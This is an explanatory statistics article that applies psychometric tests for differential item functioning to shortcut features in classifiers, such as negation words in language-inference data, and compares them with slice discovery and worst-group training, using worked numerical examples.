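# Finding features that fail on rare groups of inputs: psychometric invariance tests compared with slice discovery and worst-group training

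## How a feature can be accurate on average and wrong for a rare group

A shortcut feature is a property of an input that accompanies the right answer on most inputs but isn't what the task is about. A classifier that relies on one can score well on an ordinary test set and still fail consistently on a small group of inputs where that pattern doesn't hold. Psychometricians, who design and check tests of people, have studied since the 1960s whether a test question works the same way in every group of test takers. Machine learning researchers have separately developed methods that search for groups of inputs with many errors, and methods that train a model to do better on its worst group. The problems are similar enough that the psychometric tests might expose shortcut features too.

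A feature here is any property of an input, or any detector computed from it, that serves as a sign of the answer. Examples include the word "never" in a sentence and the activity of a single unit inside a neural network.

### Negation words in language inference

One well-documented shortcut comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

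*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that this procedure leaves clues to the label in the hypothesis alone. A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis found the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction, probably because negating the premise is the easiest way to write a false sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a boy in a large pool, which a worker turned into "Nobody is in a pool".

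Negation does not by itself make one sentence contradict another, though. The premise "The shop stood empty all morning" entails "Nobody was in the shop this morning", and a classifier that takes "nobody" as a sign of contradiction will get that pair wrong.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the counts for a standard MultiNLI training split of 206,175 pairs. A negation word appears in the hypothesis of 11,158 contradictions, 1,992 neutral pairs and 1,521 entailments. Predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears is therefore right 76% of the time, and the neutral and entailment pairs it gets wrong make up only 1.7% of all the data.

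In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured what this does to a trained model. They divided MultiNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word, and trained the language model BERT on it in the ordinary way. BERT reached 82.5% accuracy on the whole test set, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 65.7%. On the training data, accuracy was 99.9% even in the worst group, so BERT had fitted nearly every training pair, including the exceptions, but it generalized to new pairs less well in some groups than in others. The worst group need not be the smallest. Entailments with negation are the rarest, but according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tend to do worst on neutral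 pairs with negation.

These figures come from an old model. Holstege and colleagues found much higher worst-group accuracy for DeBERTa-v3, a later model of the same general type.

An accuracy gap between groups also does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into pairs that a classifier that never saw the premise got right and those it got wrong. On MultiNLI's main test set, the best of three inference models scored 87.6% on the first group and 64.1% on the second. They interpreted the gap as heavy reliance on the clues, but the second group could also contain harder sentences. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides more direct evidence for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, by removing the negation and measuring how the prediction changes.

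Some datasets contain no examples on which a shortcut fails. Jaimes found that in SNLI the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, so comparing groups within SNLI can't expose the phrase as a shortcut. Exposing it requires sentences from outside the dataset.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

The MultiNLI counts are hard to reason with because about 84% of contradictions contain none of the four negation words, so the feature misses most contradictions. A worse problem is that the exceptions are defined as the pairs where negation appears without contradiction, so finding that the feature fails on them adds no information. A useful test must use groups defined by something other than the failure itself.

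In a made-up task, 10,000 inputs are each labeled positive or negative. Of these, 9,800 are common and 200 are rare, and each group is half positive and half negative. The rare inputs might be sentence pairs from a second team of writers, whose instructions discouraged negation in false sentences and encouraged it in true ones. A yes/no feature counts as a sign of "positive" when it fires and "negative" when it doesn't. It agrees with the true label on 95% of common inputs and 30% of rare ones, for positives and negatives alike.

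| Group and true label | Inputs | Feature fires | Feature silent | Agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, positive | 4,900 | 4,655 | 245 | 4,655 |
| Common, negative | 4,900 | 245 | 4,655 | 4,655 |
| Rare, positive | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Rare, negative | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,370 |

The feature's overall accuracy is 93.7%. Each group contributes its accuracy multiplied by its share of the inputs:

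0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.937

Removing all 200 rare inputs would raise overall accuracy only from 93.7% to 95%. This 1.3-point difference is the rare group's share of inputs (0.02) times the accuracy gap between that group and the rest (0.65), so a small group has little effect on overall accuracy however badly the feature fails on it. Even if the feature were wrong on every rare input, overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

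In a rare group that is half positive and half negative, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, but the feature is right only 30% of the time. Anyone who knew which inputs were rare would get more of them right by reversing the feature's prediction on those inputs.

Precision and recall are no more help than accuracy. The feature fires on 5,000 inputs, of which 4,685 are positive, so its precision is 93.7%. There are 5,000 positives in total, so its recall is also 93.7%. Breaking down the errors by group is more informative. Of the 630 errors, 490 are on common inputs and 140 are on rare ones, so the rare group makes up 2% of the inputs but 22% of the errors. But we can only notice this if we know which inputs are rare or have some way to find out.

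### A test question that is harder for one group

Psychometricians call each question on a test an item. The latent trait, or just the trait, is the unobserved quantity that the test should measure, such as ability in mathematics or knowledge of physiology.

Suppose a mathematics test asks how much a 15% tip is on a 40-dollar restaurant bill. A student still learning English may know "tip" only as the end of an object, and could get the item wrong despite being able to calculate 15% of 40. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, discusses items like this.

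Suppose that, among students who answered exactly 14 of the other 20 items correctly, 80% of the native speakers and 50% of the language learners get the tip item right. The two groups did equally well on the rest of the test, so a difference in mathematical ability is a poor explanation for the gap, and something in the item itself may be the cause. This is differential item functioning (DIF), which Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* defines as an unequal probability of giving a response among people who have the same latent ability but come from different groups. Here the native speakers are the reference group, which serves as the standard, and the language learners are the focal group, for which the item may be failing.

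DIF and a difference in group averages are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other, and the tutorial gives an example of each case. In the first, 246 men and 405 women took a 20-item test on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state. Men averaged 12.70 correct answers and women 11.92, a statistically significant difference. Yet three statistical methods, which all compare men and women of similar ability, found no item with significant DIF. The tutorial concludes that the groups differed in their understanding of the subject. This is slightly too strong, because the samples were small for the most demanding of the three methods, so some DIF could have gone undetected. The second example is a simulation in which the total scores of 1,000 men and 1,000 women have exactly the same distribution, with an average of 11.60. The simulation builds DIF into two of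 the 20 items, and all three methods flagged both.

The 10,000-input example behaves like the simulation. The feature fires on 4,900 of the 9,800 common inputs and 100 of the 200 rare ones, which is half of each group, so comparing only how often it fires would show no difference. The groups differ when we compare inputs with the same true label. The feature fires on 95% of common positives but 30% of rare positives, and on 5% of common negatives but 70% of rare negatives.

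It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a difference in firing rates as a failure of the feature. If 80% of the rare inputs were positive and the feature worked equally well on rare and common inputs, it would fire on 77% of the rare inputs and 50% of the common ones, only because a larger share of the rare inputs is positive.

An item can show DIF without being faulty. *Checking Equity* describes an admission test for a Czech medical school in which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Content experts attributed this to women there spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because future doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Columbia Public Health calls DIF "benign" when it reflects a real difference in how the trait appears in the two groups, and "adverse" when it comes from the measurement, as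 with a misunderstood word. No statistical method cleanly separates the two, so people have to read the flagged items.

Gyll and Hayes (2026), in *A Data-Driven Evaluation of Assessment Equity in Competency-Based Education*, combined DIF screening with expert review for 32 university assessments, using about 30,000 records from courses where some groups had lower attainment. Flagged items are not unusual. *Are medical school preclinical tests biased for sex and race?* reports significant DIF in six of 40 histology questions.

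### Who plays which part

There are two sensible ways to apply this idea to machine learning. The main one here is to treat each input as a test taker and each feature as an item. The other is to treat AI models as the test takers and the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, as the items.

| Part in psychometrics | Main reading: features as items | Second reading: benchmark questions as items |
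|---|---|---|
| Test taker | An input | An AI model |
| Item | A feature | A benchmark question |
| Response | The feature fires or stays silent | The model's answer is right or wrong |
| Trait | The true label | The model's ability |
| Groups | Slices | Families of models |
| DIF | At the same label, the feature fires at different rates in different slices | At the same ability, the question is harder for one family |

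A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, whether or not anyone has recorded it. In the example, the common inputs are the reference group and the rare slice is the focal group.

A sentence pair can be treated as a test taker because the data have the same layout. A school test yields a grid with a row for each student, a column for each item and a yes or no in every cell. Applying a set of features to a set of inputs yields the same kind of grid, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. Each cell must record whether the feature fired, not whether it was correct to fire, because correctness already includes the label, which has to be held fixed. Machine learning has an advantage here because a labelled dataset records the true label of every input, while psychometricians can only estimate a student's ability.

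In the second reading, differential item functioning (DIF) would indicate a different problem. If the text of one question had leaked into the training data of one family of models, that question would be easier for those models than their ability on the other questions would predict.

### What machine learning does about rare groups

Slice discovery is an automatic search for slices on which a model makes unusually many errors, and *AGRO* (2022) is one method for it. In the example, the search would start with the 10,000 inputs and the 630 errors, without labels showing which inputs are rare. Ideally, it would return a slice made up mostly of the 200 rare inputs.

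Worst-group training changes the model itself by trying to minimise the error on the worst-off group, rather than the average error over all inputs as ordinary training does. The method of Sagawa and colleagues requires a group label for every training input. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) aims to get the same benefit without those labels.

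## What it means for a feature to work the same way in every group

The feature in the 10,000-input example fails on the rare inputs by any reasonable standard. Other features are harder to judge, because "works the same way in every group" can mean several things, and a feature can meet one definition but not another.

### Measurement invariance

The psychometric standard is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took the definition from earlier work by Gideon Mellenbergh. Among people with the same level of the trait, responses must have the same distribution in every group. With R for the response, T for the trait and G for the group:

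P(R | T, G) = P(R | T)

The equality must hold at every level of the trait. The groups may still differ in their average level of the trait, and Meredith's theorems assume that the trait and group membership are related.

When the trait is the true label, a yes/no feature is invariant if its hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in every group. The hit rate is the share of positives on which the feature fires, and the false alarm rate is the share of negatives on which it fires. The feature in the 10,000-input example is far from invariant, because both rates differ widely between common and rare inputs.

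Meredith proved that invariance holds however people are selected by group, so changing the mix of groups does not change the response probabilities at each trait level. If rare inputs grew from 2% to half of the data, an invariant feature would keep its overall hit rate, while the hit rate of the feature in the example would fall from 93.7% to 62.5%.

Invariance always refers to particular groups, though. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not once each sex is divided by age. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of common positives, whatever their length. It also fires on 90 of 100 rare positives, including all 50 short ones but only 40 of the 50 long ones. Comparing rare with common positives would show no difference and would miss the failure on long rare inputs.

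Many features produce a number, such as the activity of a unit in a neural network. Such a feature can have the same average in two groups and still work differently in each. Suppose the activity on positives follows a bell curve with an average of 1 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 for common inputs and 2 for rare ones. If any activity above 0 counts as firing, the feature fires on 84% of common positives and 69% of rare ones. Meredith similarly worried that if admissions test scores vary more in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of getting in.

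Checking several cut-offs helps, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that no finite number of cut-offs can guarantee equal distributions when a score can take infinitely many values. For a yes/no feature, the hit rate and false alarm rate are a complete check.

The same definition applies when AI models take the test. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that a language model's score on a human personality test should not be read as a measure of personality unless someone first shows that the questions relate to the trait in models as they do in people.

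### Separation, sufficiency and worst-group accuracy

Research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike, uses a closely related condition called separation. Separation requires the prediction to have the same distribution in every group, given the true label. For a yes/no prediction, this means that every group has the same hit rate and the same false alarm rate. Separation is the same equation as measurement invariance, with the true label in place of the trait.

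*A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023) formally defines separation and differential item functioning (DIF) and adapts DIF tests to algorithms. The main difference is that separation compares groups at the same recorded label, while DIF compares them at the same estimated ability.

Sufficiency swaps the prediction and the label. Given the prediction, the true label Y must have the same distribution in every group:

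P(Y | R, G) = P(Y | R)

A "yes" must mean the same thing in every group. When the prediction is a probability, calibration by group is a stricter version of this requirement. For example, of the inputs in each group that receive a score of 0.8, 80% must be positive.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) associates separation with the point of view of the person being evaluated, and sufficiency with that of the decision maker. For example, a healthy patient cares how often a medical test gives healthy people a false positive, while a doctor who sees a positive result needs to know how often positive results are correct.

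Worst-group accuracy is a feature's accuracy in the group where it does worst, so it doesn't show whether the feature is equally accurate in every group. A feature that is right 70% of the time in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 70%, and so does one that is right 70% of the time in one group and 95% in another.

### An invariant feature whose "yes" means different things

Suppose a feature has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate in both group A and group B, which have 1,000 inputs each. Half of the inputs in group A are positive, but only 2% of those in group B are.

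| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 20 |
| Positives on which the feature fires | 450 | 18 |
| Negatives on which the feature fires | 50 | 98 |
| Share of "yes" predictions that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 18 of 116 (15.5%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The feature is invariant, so it satisfies separation, and its worst-group accuracy is 90%. But it badly violates sufficiency, because a "yes" is usually right in group A and usually wrong in group B.

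The feature fires nine times as often on positives as on negatives, so its firing multiplies the odds that an input is positive by nine. In group A the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. In group B they rise from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49, which is a probability of 15.5%. The feature provides equally strong evidence in both groups, but the groups have different base rates (shares of positives). Anyone who knows the base rates can correct for this without changing the feature.

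A feature can also satisfy sufficiency and violate invariance. Suppose group C has 1,000 inputs, 30% of them positive. The feature fires on 250 inputs, of which 225 are positive, and does not fire on the other 750, of which 75 are positive. It is therefore right 90% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, as in group A. But its hit rate is only 75% and its false alarm rate is 3.6%, so a DIF test with enough data would flag it. Its accuracy is again 90% in both groups, so comparing accuracies would not reveal the difference.

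No feature could mean the same thing in group B as in group A, where 90% of the inputs on which it fires are positive, as are 10% of those on which it does not fire. Matching those rates would require at least 10% of group B's inputs to be positive, and fewer are. Predictive parity is a weaker condition that only compares how often inputs are positive when the feature fires. A feature could meet it in group B with the same 90% hit rate, but its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%.

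### Which demand each method pursues

DIF tests look for violations of measurement invariance, one item at a time. The machine learning methods mostly pursue something else.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DIF tests | The trait or true label | The feature fires equally often in every group |
| Invariant risk minimization | The learned representation | The share of positives is equal in every group |
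| Multicalibration | The predicted probability | The share of positives matches the prediction in every group |
| Worst-group training | Nothing | The highest average loss in any group is as low as possible |

Invariant risk minimization is a training method for data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a representation of the input, which amounts to a set of learned features, such that a single classifier on top of it is the best possible one in every environment at once. With the usual loss functions, the best classifier predicts the probability of a positive given the representation. If Φ(X) is the representation of input X, the method therefore aims for

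P(Y | Φ(X), G) = P(Y | Φ(X))

This condition is sufficiency, applied to a representation instead of a final prediction. If the feature were the entire representation, it would violate the condition in groups A and B even though it is invariant there, and satisfy it in groups A and C even though it has DIF there. Adding other features that reveal the base rate could change the result, because the condition applies to all the features together.

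Multicalibration extends calibration by group from a few groups to a large collection of overlapping ones, such as every group that a simple rule can define from the recorded attributes. For each group and each predicted probability v, the share of positives among members with that prediction must be close to v, though definitions make exceptions for very small sets of inputs. The condition concerns the model's final predictions, so it doesn't identify which feature caused a violation.

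As a formula, the aim of worst-group training is to

minimize over models: max over groups g of average loss in g

What this achieves depends on the choice of groups. A feature that never fired in group B would miss all 20 positives there and still be 98% accurate. The six MultiNLI groups of Sagawa and colleagues avoid this problem because all inputs in a group have the same label. Accuracy in a group of positives is then the hit rate, and accuracy in a group of negatives is one minus the false alarm rate. Worst-group accuracy and separation therefore depend on the same rates, but worst-group training tries to raise the lowest accuracy, while separation requires the hit rates and false alarm rates to match across groups.

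Some machine learning methods try to meet the psychometric demand by training representations to have the same distribution in every group among inputs of the same class. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) derives a conflict between this kind of invariance and both sufficiency and calibration by group.

### Why the demands conflict

When groups have different base rates, a yes/no feature can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it is always right or always wrong. If the feature is invariant, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a positive by the same number in every group. Groups with different base rates start from different odds, so they end at different odds. Apart from the always-wrong feature, the only exception is a feature with a false alarm rate of zero, for which a "yes" is always right. By the same reasoning, the odds after a "no" are equal across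 groups only if the hit rate is 100%. Smola and Smola prove the corresponding result for scores.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a risk score: calibration within each group, equal average scores for positives in both groups, and equal average scores for negatives in both groups. It proves that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a score that approximately meets them must be close to one of these two cases.

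Their work followed a dispute over COMPAS, which scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. As Smola and Smola recount, the news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica was describing a failure of separation and the developer was defending calibration.

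Psychometricians had reached a similar result two decades earlier. Test developers often check for predictive invariance, which means that people with the same test score have the same distribution of some later outcome, such as college grades, whatever their group. In work beginning in 1995, Roger Millsap showed that measurement invariance and predictive invariance generally cannot both hold when the groups' trait distributions differ.

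The standard form of the result assumes that one trait underlies both the test and the outcome, and that the relationships are linear. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, describes the consequences for the lines that predict the outcome from the score. If measurement is fully invariant, the lines have equal slopes only when the trait has the same variance in both groups. If the slopes are equal, the group with the higher average trait has the higher line. So a single line fits both groups only when the trait has the same average and variance in each.

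The cause is measurement error. A test score reflects partly the trait and partly chance, so the best estimate of someone's trait lies between the score and the average of that person's group. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives a formula for the difference this makes. When the test is equally reliable in both groups, two people with the same score differ in expected trait by

(difference in group averages) × (1 − reliability)

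If one group's average is one standard deviation lower than the other's and the test's reliability is 0.8, then among people with the same score, the expected trait level is 0.2 standard deviations lower for members of the lower group. This difference disappears when the test is perfectly reliable, much as the fairness conflict disappears when prediction is perfect.

The fairness theorems are broader than Millsap's result in one respect, because they hold for any score and need no linear model. But they apply to a recorded yes/no outcome, whereas Millsap's result is about an unobserved trait that the outcome is only another imperfect measure of.

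People have used predictive invariance as evidence that a test is unbiased. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticizes the 1999 US testing standards for describing equal prediction lines as a broadly accepted definition of no bias, two years after Millsap had published a clear account of the problem. Under Millsap's conditions, equal prediction lines for groups with different average traits are a sign that the test does not measure the groups in the same way. The equivalent mistake in machine learning would be to check calibration by group and conclude that the model detects positives equally well in every group. If the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, calibration in every group implies that the scores of positives, or those of negatives, are distributed differently across groups.

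Both kinds of invariance can also fail together. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) used data from 176 US colleges and rejected measurement invariance of the SAT mathematics test in 74.5% of their comparisons between Black and white students. Differences in the prediction lines were relatively more common where they found these measurement differences. Their summary of Millsap, that the absence of one kind of invariance implies the presence of the other when average traits differ, is therefore too strong.

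Which criterion to prefer depends on the purpose. Someone who acts on a prediction needs to know how often it is right in the group at hand, so sufficiency is the natural choice. For finding shortcut features, measurement invariance has the advantage that a change in base rates alone does not violate it. It also suits data like SNLI and MultiNLI, where the writers knew the label before they chose the words. Comparing how often two teams of writers put "nobody" in a contradiction then compares their habits, regardless of the share of contradictions in each team's output.

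### When the label hides a continuous trait

Measurement invariance and separation are equivalent only if the label is treated as the whole trait. Often a yes/no label divides a continuous trait, such as how toxic a comment is. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that a test can then be invariant at every level of the trait and still have different hit rates across groups.

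In one example, everyone with a trait level above 0 is suitable, and the test wrongly rejects 16% of people at level 1 and 2% of people at level 2, whatever their group. In one group, 80% of people are at level 1 and 20% are at level 2. In the other group, the shares are reversed. The test therefore rejects 13% of suitable people in the first group and 5% in the second, only because more people in the first group are at level 1, closer to the cutoff.

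Likewise, if rare positives tend to be more borderline than common ones, a feature will have a lower hit rate on them even if it responds identically to equally clear cases in both groups. A comparison that holds only the label constant would count this difference as DIF.

### Equally poor in every group

An invariance test compares groups with each other, so it cannot show whether a feature is accurate. A feature that fires at random on half of all inputs has a 50% hit rate and a 50% false alarm rate in every group, so it passes the test but carries no information about the label. A feature that fires on 30% of positives and 70% of negatives in every group also passes, even though it is wrong on 70% of inputs.

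Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem with both features, since it is only 50% for the first and 30% for the second. A simpler check is to compare each feature's hit rate with its false alarm rate before comparing groups. A feature that doesn't fire more often on positives than on negatives is not a sign of the positive label, however consistently it behaves across groups.

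## How to test a feature when the groups are known

When inputs are already labeled as common or rare, ordinary statistics are enough to check a feature for DIF. The four methods psychometricians mainly use are the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression, the likelihood-ratio test from item response theory, and multi-group factor analysis. They differ in how they measure the trait level and in which differences they can detect. The Mantel-Haenszel test, the simplest of the four, can miss a feature that reverses completely in the rare group.

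### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel devised their test for biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Running the test requires each test taker's group, response to the item and value on the matching variable, which is usually the total test score.

The analyst first groups test takers with similar scores into strata. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses ten ability levels. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses three, with AI models as the test takers and the questions of a safety benchmark as the items. When we test a feature and match on the true label, there are only two strata, the positives and the negatives.

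Each stratum k then yields four counts, which add up to N:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A | B |
| Focal group | C | D |

Within one stratum, the odds ratio AD/BC is the odds of firing in the reference group divided by the odds in the focal group. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio pools the strata:

α = Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N)

where Σ means adding up over all strata. A value of 1 indicates no DIF. A value above 1 means that, at the same trait level, the feature fires more readily in the reference group.

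To check whether chance could explain the result, the test compares A in each stratum with E, the count expected if both groups behaved alike, which is (A + B)(A + C)/N. With V for the variance of A under the same assumption, the statistic is

χ² = (|Σ (A − E)| − 0.5)² / Σ V

The item fails if the test statistic exceeds 3.84, which would happen about 5% of the time without any differential item functioning (DIF). The formula adds up the differences before squaring them, so a positive difference in one stratum can cancel a negative one in another.

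A 5% false-alarm rate is too high when testing thousands of features, since 10,000 sound features would produce about 500 false alarms. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* therefore simulates 5,000 sets of responses without DIF, records the largest |ln α| among all the items in each set, and places its strict cut-off at the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed.

### How large a difference counts

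With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the US organization that develops the GRE, therefore also classifies items by the size of the difference. It converts the odds ratio to a scale called MH D-DIF:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln α

Negative values mean that the item is harder for the focal group. The classes depend on the absolute value:

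| ETS class | Absolute value of MH D-DIF | Odds ratio at the lower limit | Focal group's chance of success where the reference group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | | |
| B, moderate | At least 1, but not in class C | 1.53 | 39% |
| C, large | At least 1.5 and significantly above 1 | 1.89 | 35% |

In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) simulated tests to see how well effect-size classes work. In samples of 10,000 where a few items had strong differential item functioning (DIF), significance tests wrongly flagged 36% of the items without DIF, but the effect sizes of these false alarms fell in the negligible class.

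The classes in the table depend on the method used, because other DIF methods have their own effect sizes and cut-offs. Cichrová and colleagues give an example from a health survey of 180,553 adolescents. At the same average level of overall complaints, nearly 83% of 15-year-olds and 70% of 11-year-olds reported difficulty sleeping. By the established cut-offs, this difference was negligible, moderate or large, depending on the measure.

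### A reversed feature with an odds ratio of 1

In the 10,000-input example, the feature has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate on common inputs, but a 30% hit rate and a 70% false alarm rate on rare ones. Each stratum contains 4,900 common inputs and 100 rare ones. Among positives, the odds ratio is (4,655 × 70)/(245 × 30), or 44.3. Among negatives it is the reverse, (245 × 30)/(4,655 × 70), or 0.023. Both are enormous differences, but pooling them gives

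α = (4,655 × 70/5,000 + 245 × 30/5,000) / (245 × 30/5,000 + 4,655 × 70/5,000) = 66.64/66.64 = 1

Among common inputs, the feature fires on 63.7 more positives than expected and 63.7 fewer negatives, so the differences sum to zero. The χ² statistic is 0.02 and MH D-DIF is 0. The ETS rule therefore puts the feature in class A, even though it points the wrong way on most rare inputs.

The cancellation is exact only because half of the rare inputs are positive. If 80% of them were positive, with the same hit and false alarm rates, the odds ratio would be 3.6. The odds ratio therefore depends on the mix of labels in the rare group as well as on the feature.

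According to Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the difference in success rates over the strata, usually weighting each stratum by its number of focal group members. Here the feature fires 65 percentage points less often on rare positives than on common ones and 65 points more often on rare negatives, so the average is again zero. *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes signed summaries like this one from absolute summaries, which ignore the direction of each difference. An absolute average would be 65 points.

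Another remedy is to recode the response as "feature correct" instead of "feature fires". This leaves the positives unchanged but swaps the two columns for the negatives, where the feature is correct when it doesn't fire. The odds ratio is then 44.3 in both strata and overall. MH D-DIF is −8.9, about six times the limit for class C, and χ² is about 1,390. The recoding doesn't mix up the label with the response, as long as the test still compares positives with positives and negatives with negatives.

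Recoding hides a different kind of failure, though. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of common positives and 20% of common negatives, but on 90% of rare positives and 30% of rare negatives. The extra firing on rare inputs raises accuracy on positives and lowers it on negatives by the same amount, so the feature is right 80% of the time in both groups. The odds ratio is exactly 1 when responses are coded as "correct", but 0.52 when they are coded as "fires", with a χ² of 11.6, well above the cut-off.

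### Logistic regression with a group-by-trait term

Logistic regression uses the same data but doesn't force the strata into a single odds ratio. With T for the trait and G for the group (0 for reference and 1 for focal), the model is

ln(odds that the feature fires) = β0 + β1 T + β2 G + β3 T G

If β3 is zero, the group shifts the log odds by the same amount, β2, at every trait level, which is uniform DIF. If β3 is not zero, the shift depends on the trait level, which is nonuniform DIF. Analysts fit the model with and without certain terms and compare the fits. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed responses. Three comparisons are common:

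| Question | Terms tested | Cut-off at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any DIF? | β2 and β3 together | 5.99 |
| Is there uniform DIF? | β2, with β3 fixed at zero | 3.84 |
| Is there nonuniform DIF? | β3 | 3.84 |

In the 10,000-input example, T is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, and the fitted coefficients are β0 = −2.9, β1 = 5.9, β2 = 3.8 and β3 = −7.6. A positive label raises the log odds of firing by 5.9 on common inputs but lowers them by 1.7 (7.6 − 5.9) on rare inputs, so on rare inputs the feature fires less often on positives than on negatives. The test statistic for any DIF is 568, above the cut-off of 5.99.

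The test for uniform DIF gives zero because fixing β3 at zero makes the opposite group differences cancel again. An analyst who ran only this test would miss the reversal, as they would with Mantel-Haenszel. In the full model, the β2 of 3.8 is the group difference among negatives, the inputs with T = 0, so it doesn't indicate uniform DIF.

Mantel-Haenszel can detect some nonuniform DIF. Suppose the rare group in the example keeps its 30% hit rate but has the usual 5% false alarm rate, so the feature does unusually badly only on the group's positives. In the logistic model β2 is zero and β3 is −3.8, so all of the DIF is nonuniform. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is still 11.4, large enough to flag the feature, because no opposite difference among negatives cancels the one among positives. The odds ratio is 44.3 among positives and 1 among negatives, so 11.4 describes neither stratum.

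| Hit and false alarm rates, common inputs | Hit and false alarm rates, rare inputs | Odds ratio, coded as "fires" | Odds ratio, coded as "correct" | Logistic test for any DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5% | 30%, 70% | 1 | 44.3 | 568 |
| 95%, 5% | 30%, 5% | 11.4 | 11.4 | 284 |
| 80%, 20% | 90%, 30% | 0.52 | 1 | 12.7 |

Mantel-Haenszel is poor at detecting differences that change direction across trait levels, but it can detect differences that vary only in size. This matters less for exam questions, because test developers seldom keep a question that stronger students get wrong more often than weaker ones. It matters more for shortcut features, where a reversal in the rare group is one of the main things to look for. The logistic test for any DIF detects all three cases in the table and gives the same value for either coding.

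When the label has only two values, the logistic model has four coefficients for four firing rates, so it fits the rates perfectly. The group differences in hit rate and false alarm rate are worth reporting alongside any pooled statistic. With a graded trait, such as how toxic a comment is, the model assumes that the log odds of firing change linearly with the trait. Suk and Han warn that a wrong model can falsely indicate a difference between groups. Mantel-Haenszel avoids this risk because it assumes no particular curve.

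The usual effect size for logistic regression is the increase in R², a measure of how well the model predicts the responses, from adding the group terms. Under older cut-offs, class B starts at 0.035 and class C at 0.07. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, these cut-offs put only 9% of items with nonuniform DIF in the right class. The researchers propose 0.002 and 0.008 for nonuniform DIF, which classified 42% correctly. Part of the remaining error comes from the significance test, which missed 47% of the items with nonuniform DIF. A small effect size is therefore poor evidence that a feature works the same way in both groups.

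### The item-response likelihood-ratio test

So far the trait level has been an observed quantity, either a test score or a label. Item response theory estimates it together with the properties of the items. In its two-parameter model, each item j has a discrimination a, which says how sharply the response depends on the trait, and an intercept d:

ln(odds that item j fires) = a T + d

The item's difficulty, b = −d/a, is the trait level at which the probability of firing is 50%. DIF means that a or d differs between groups. It is uniform if only d differs and nonuniform if a differs.

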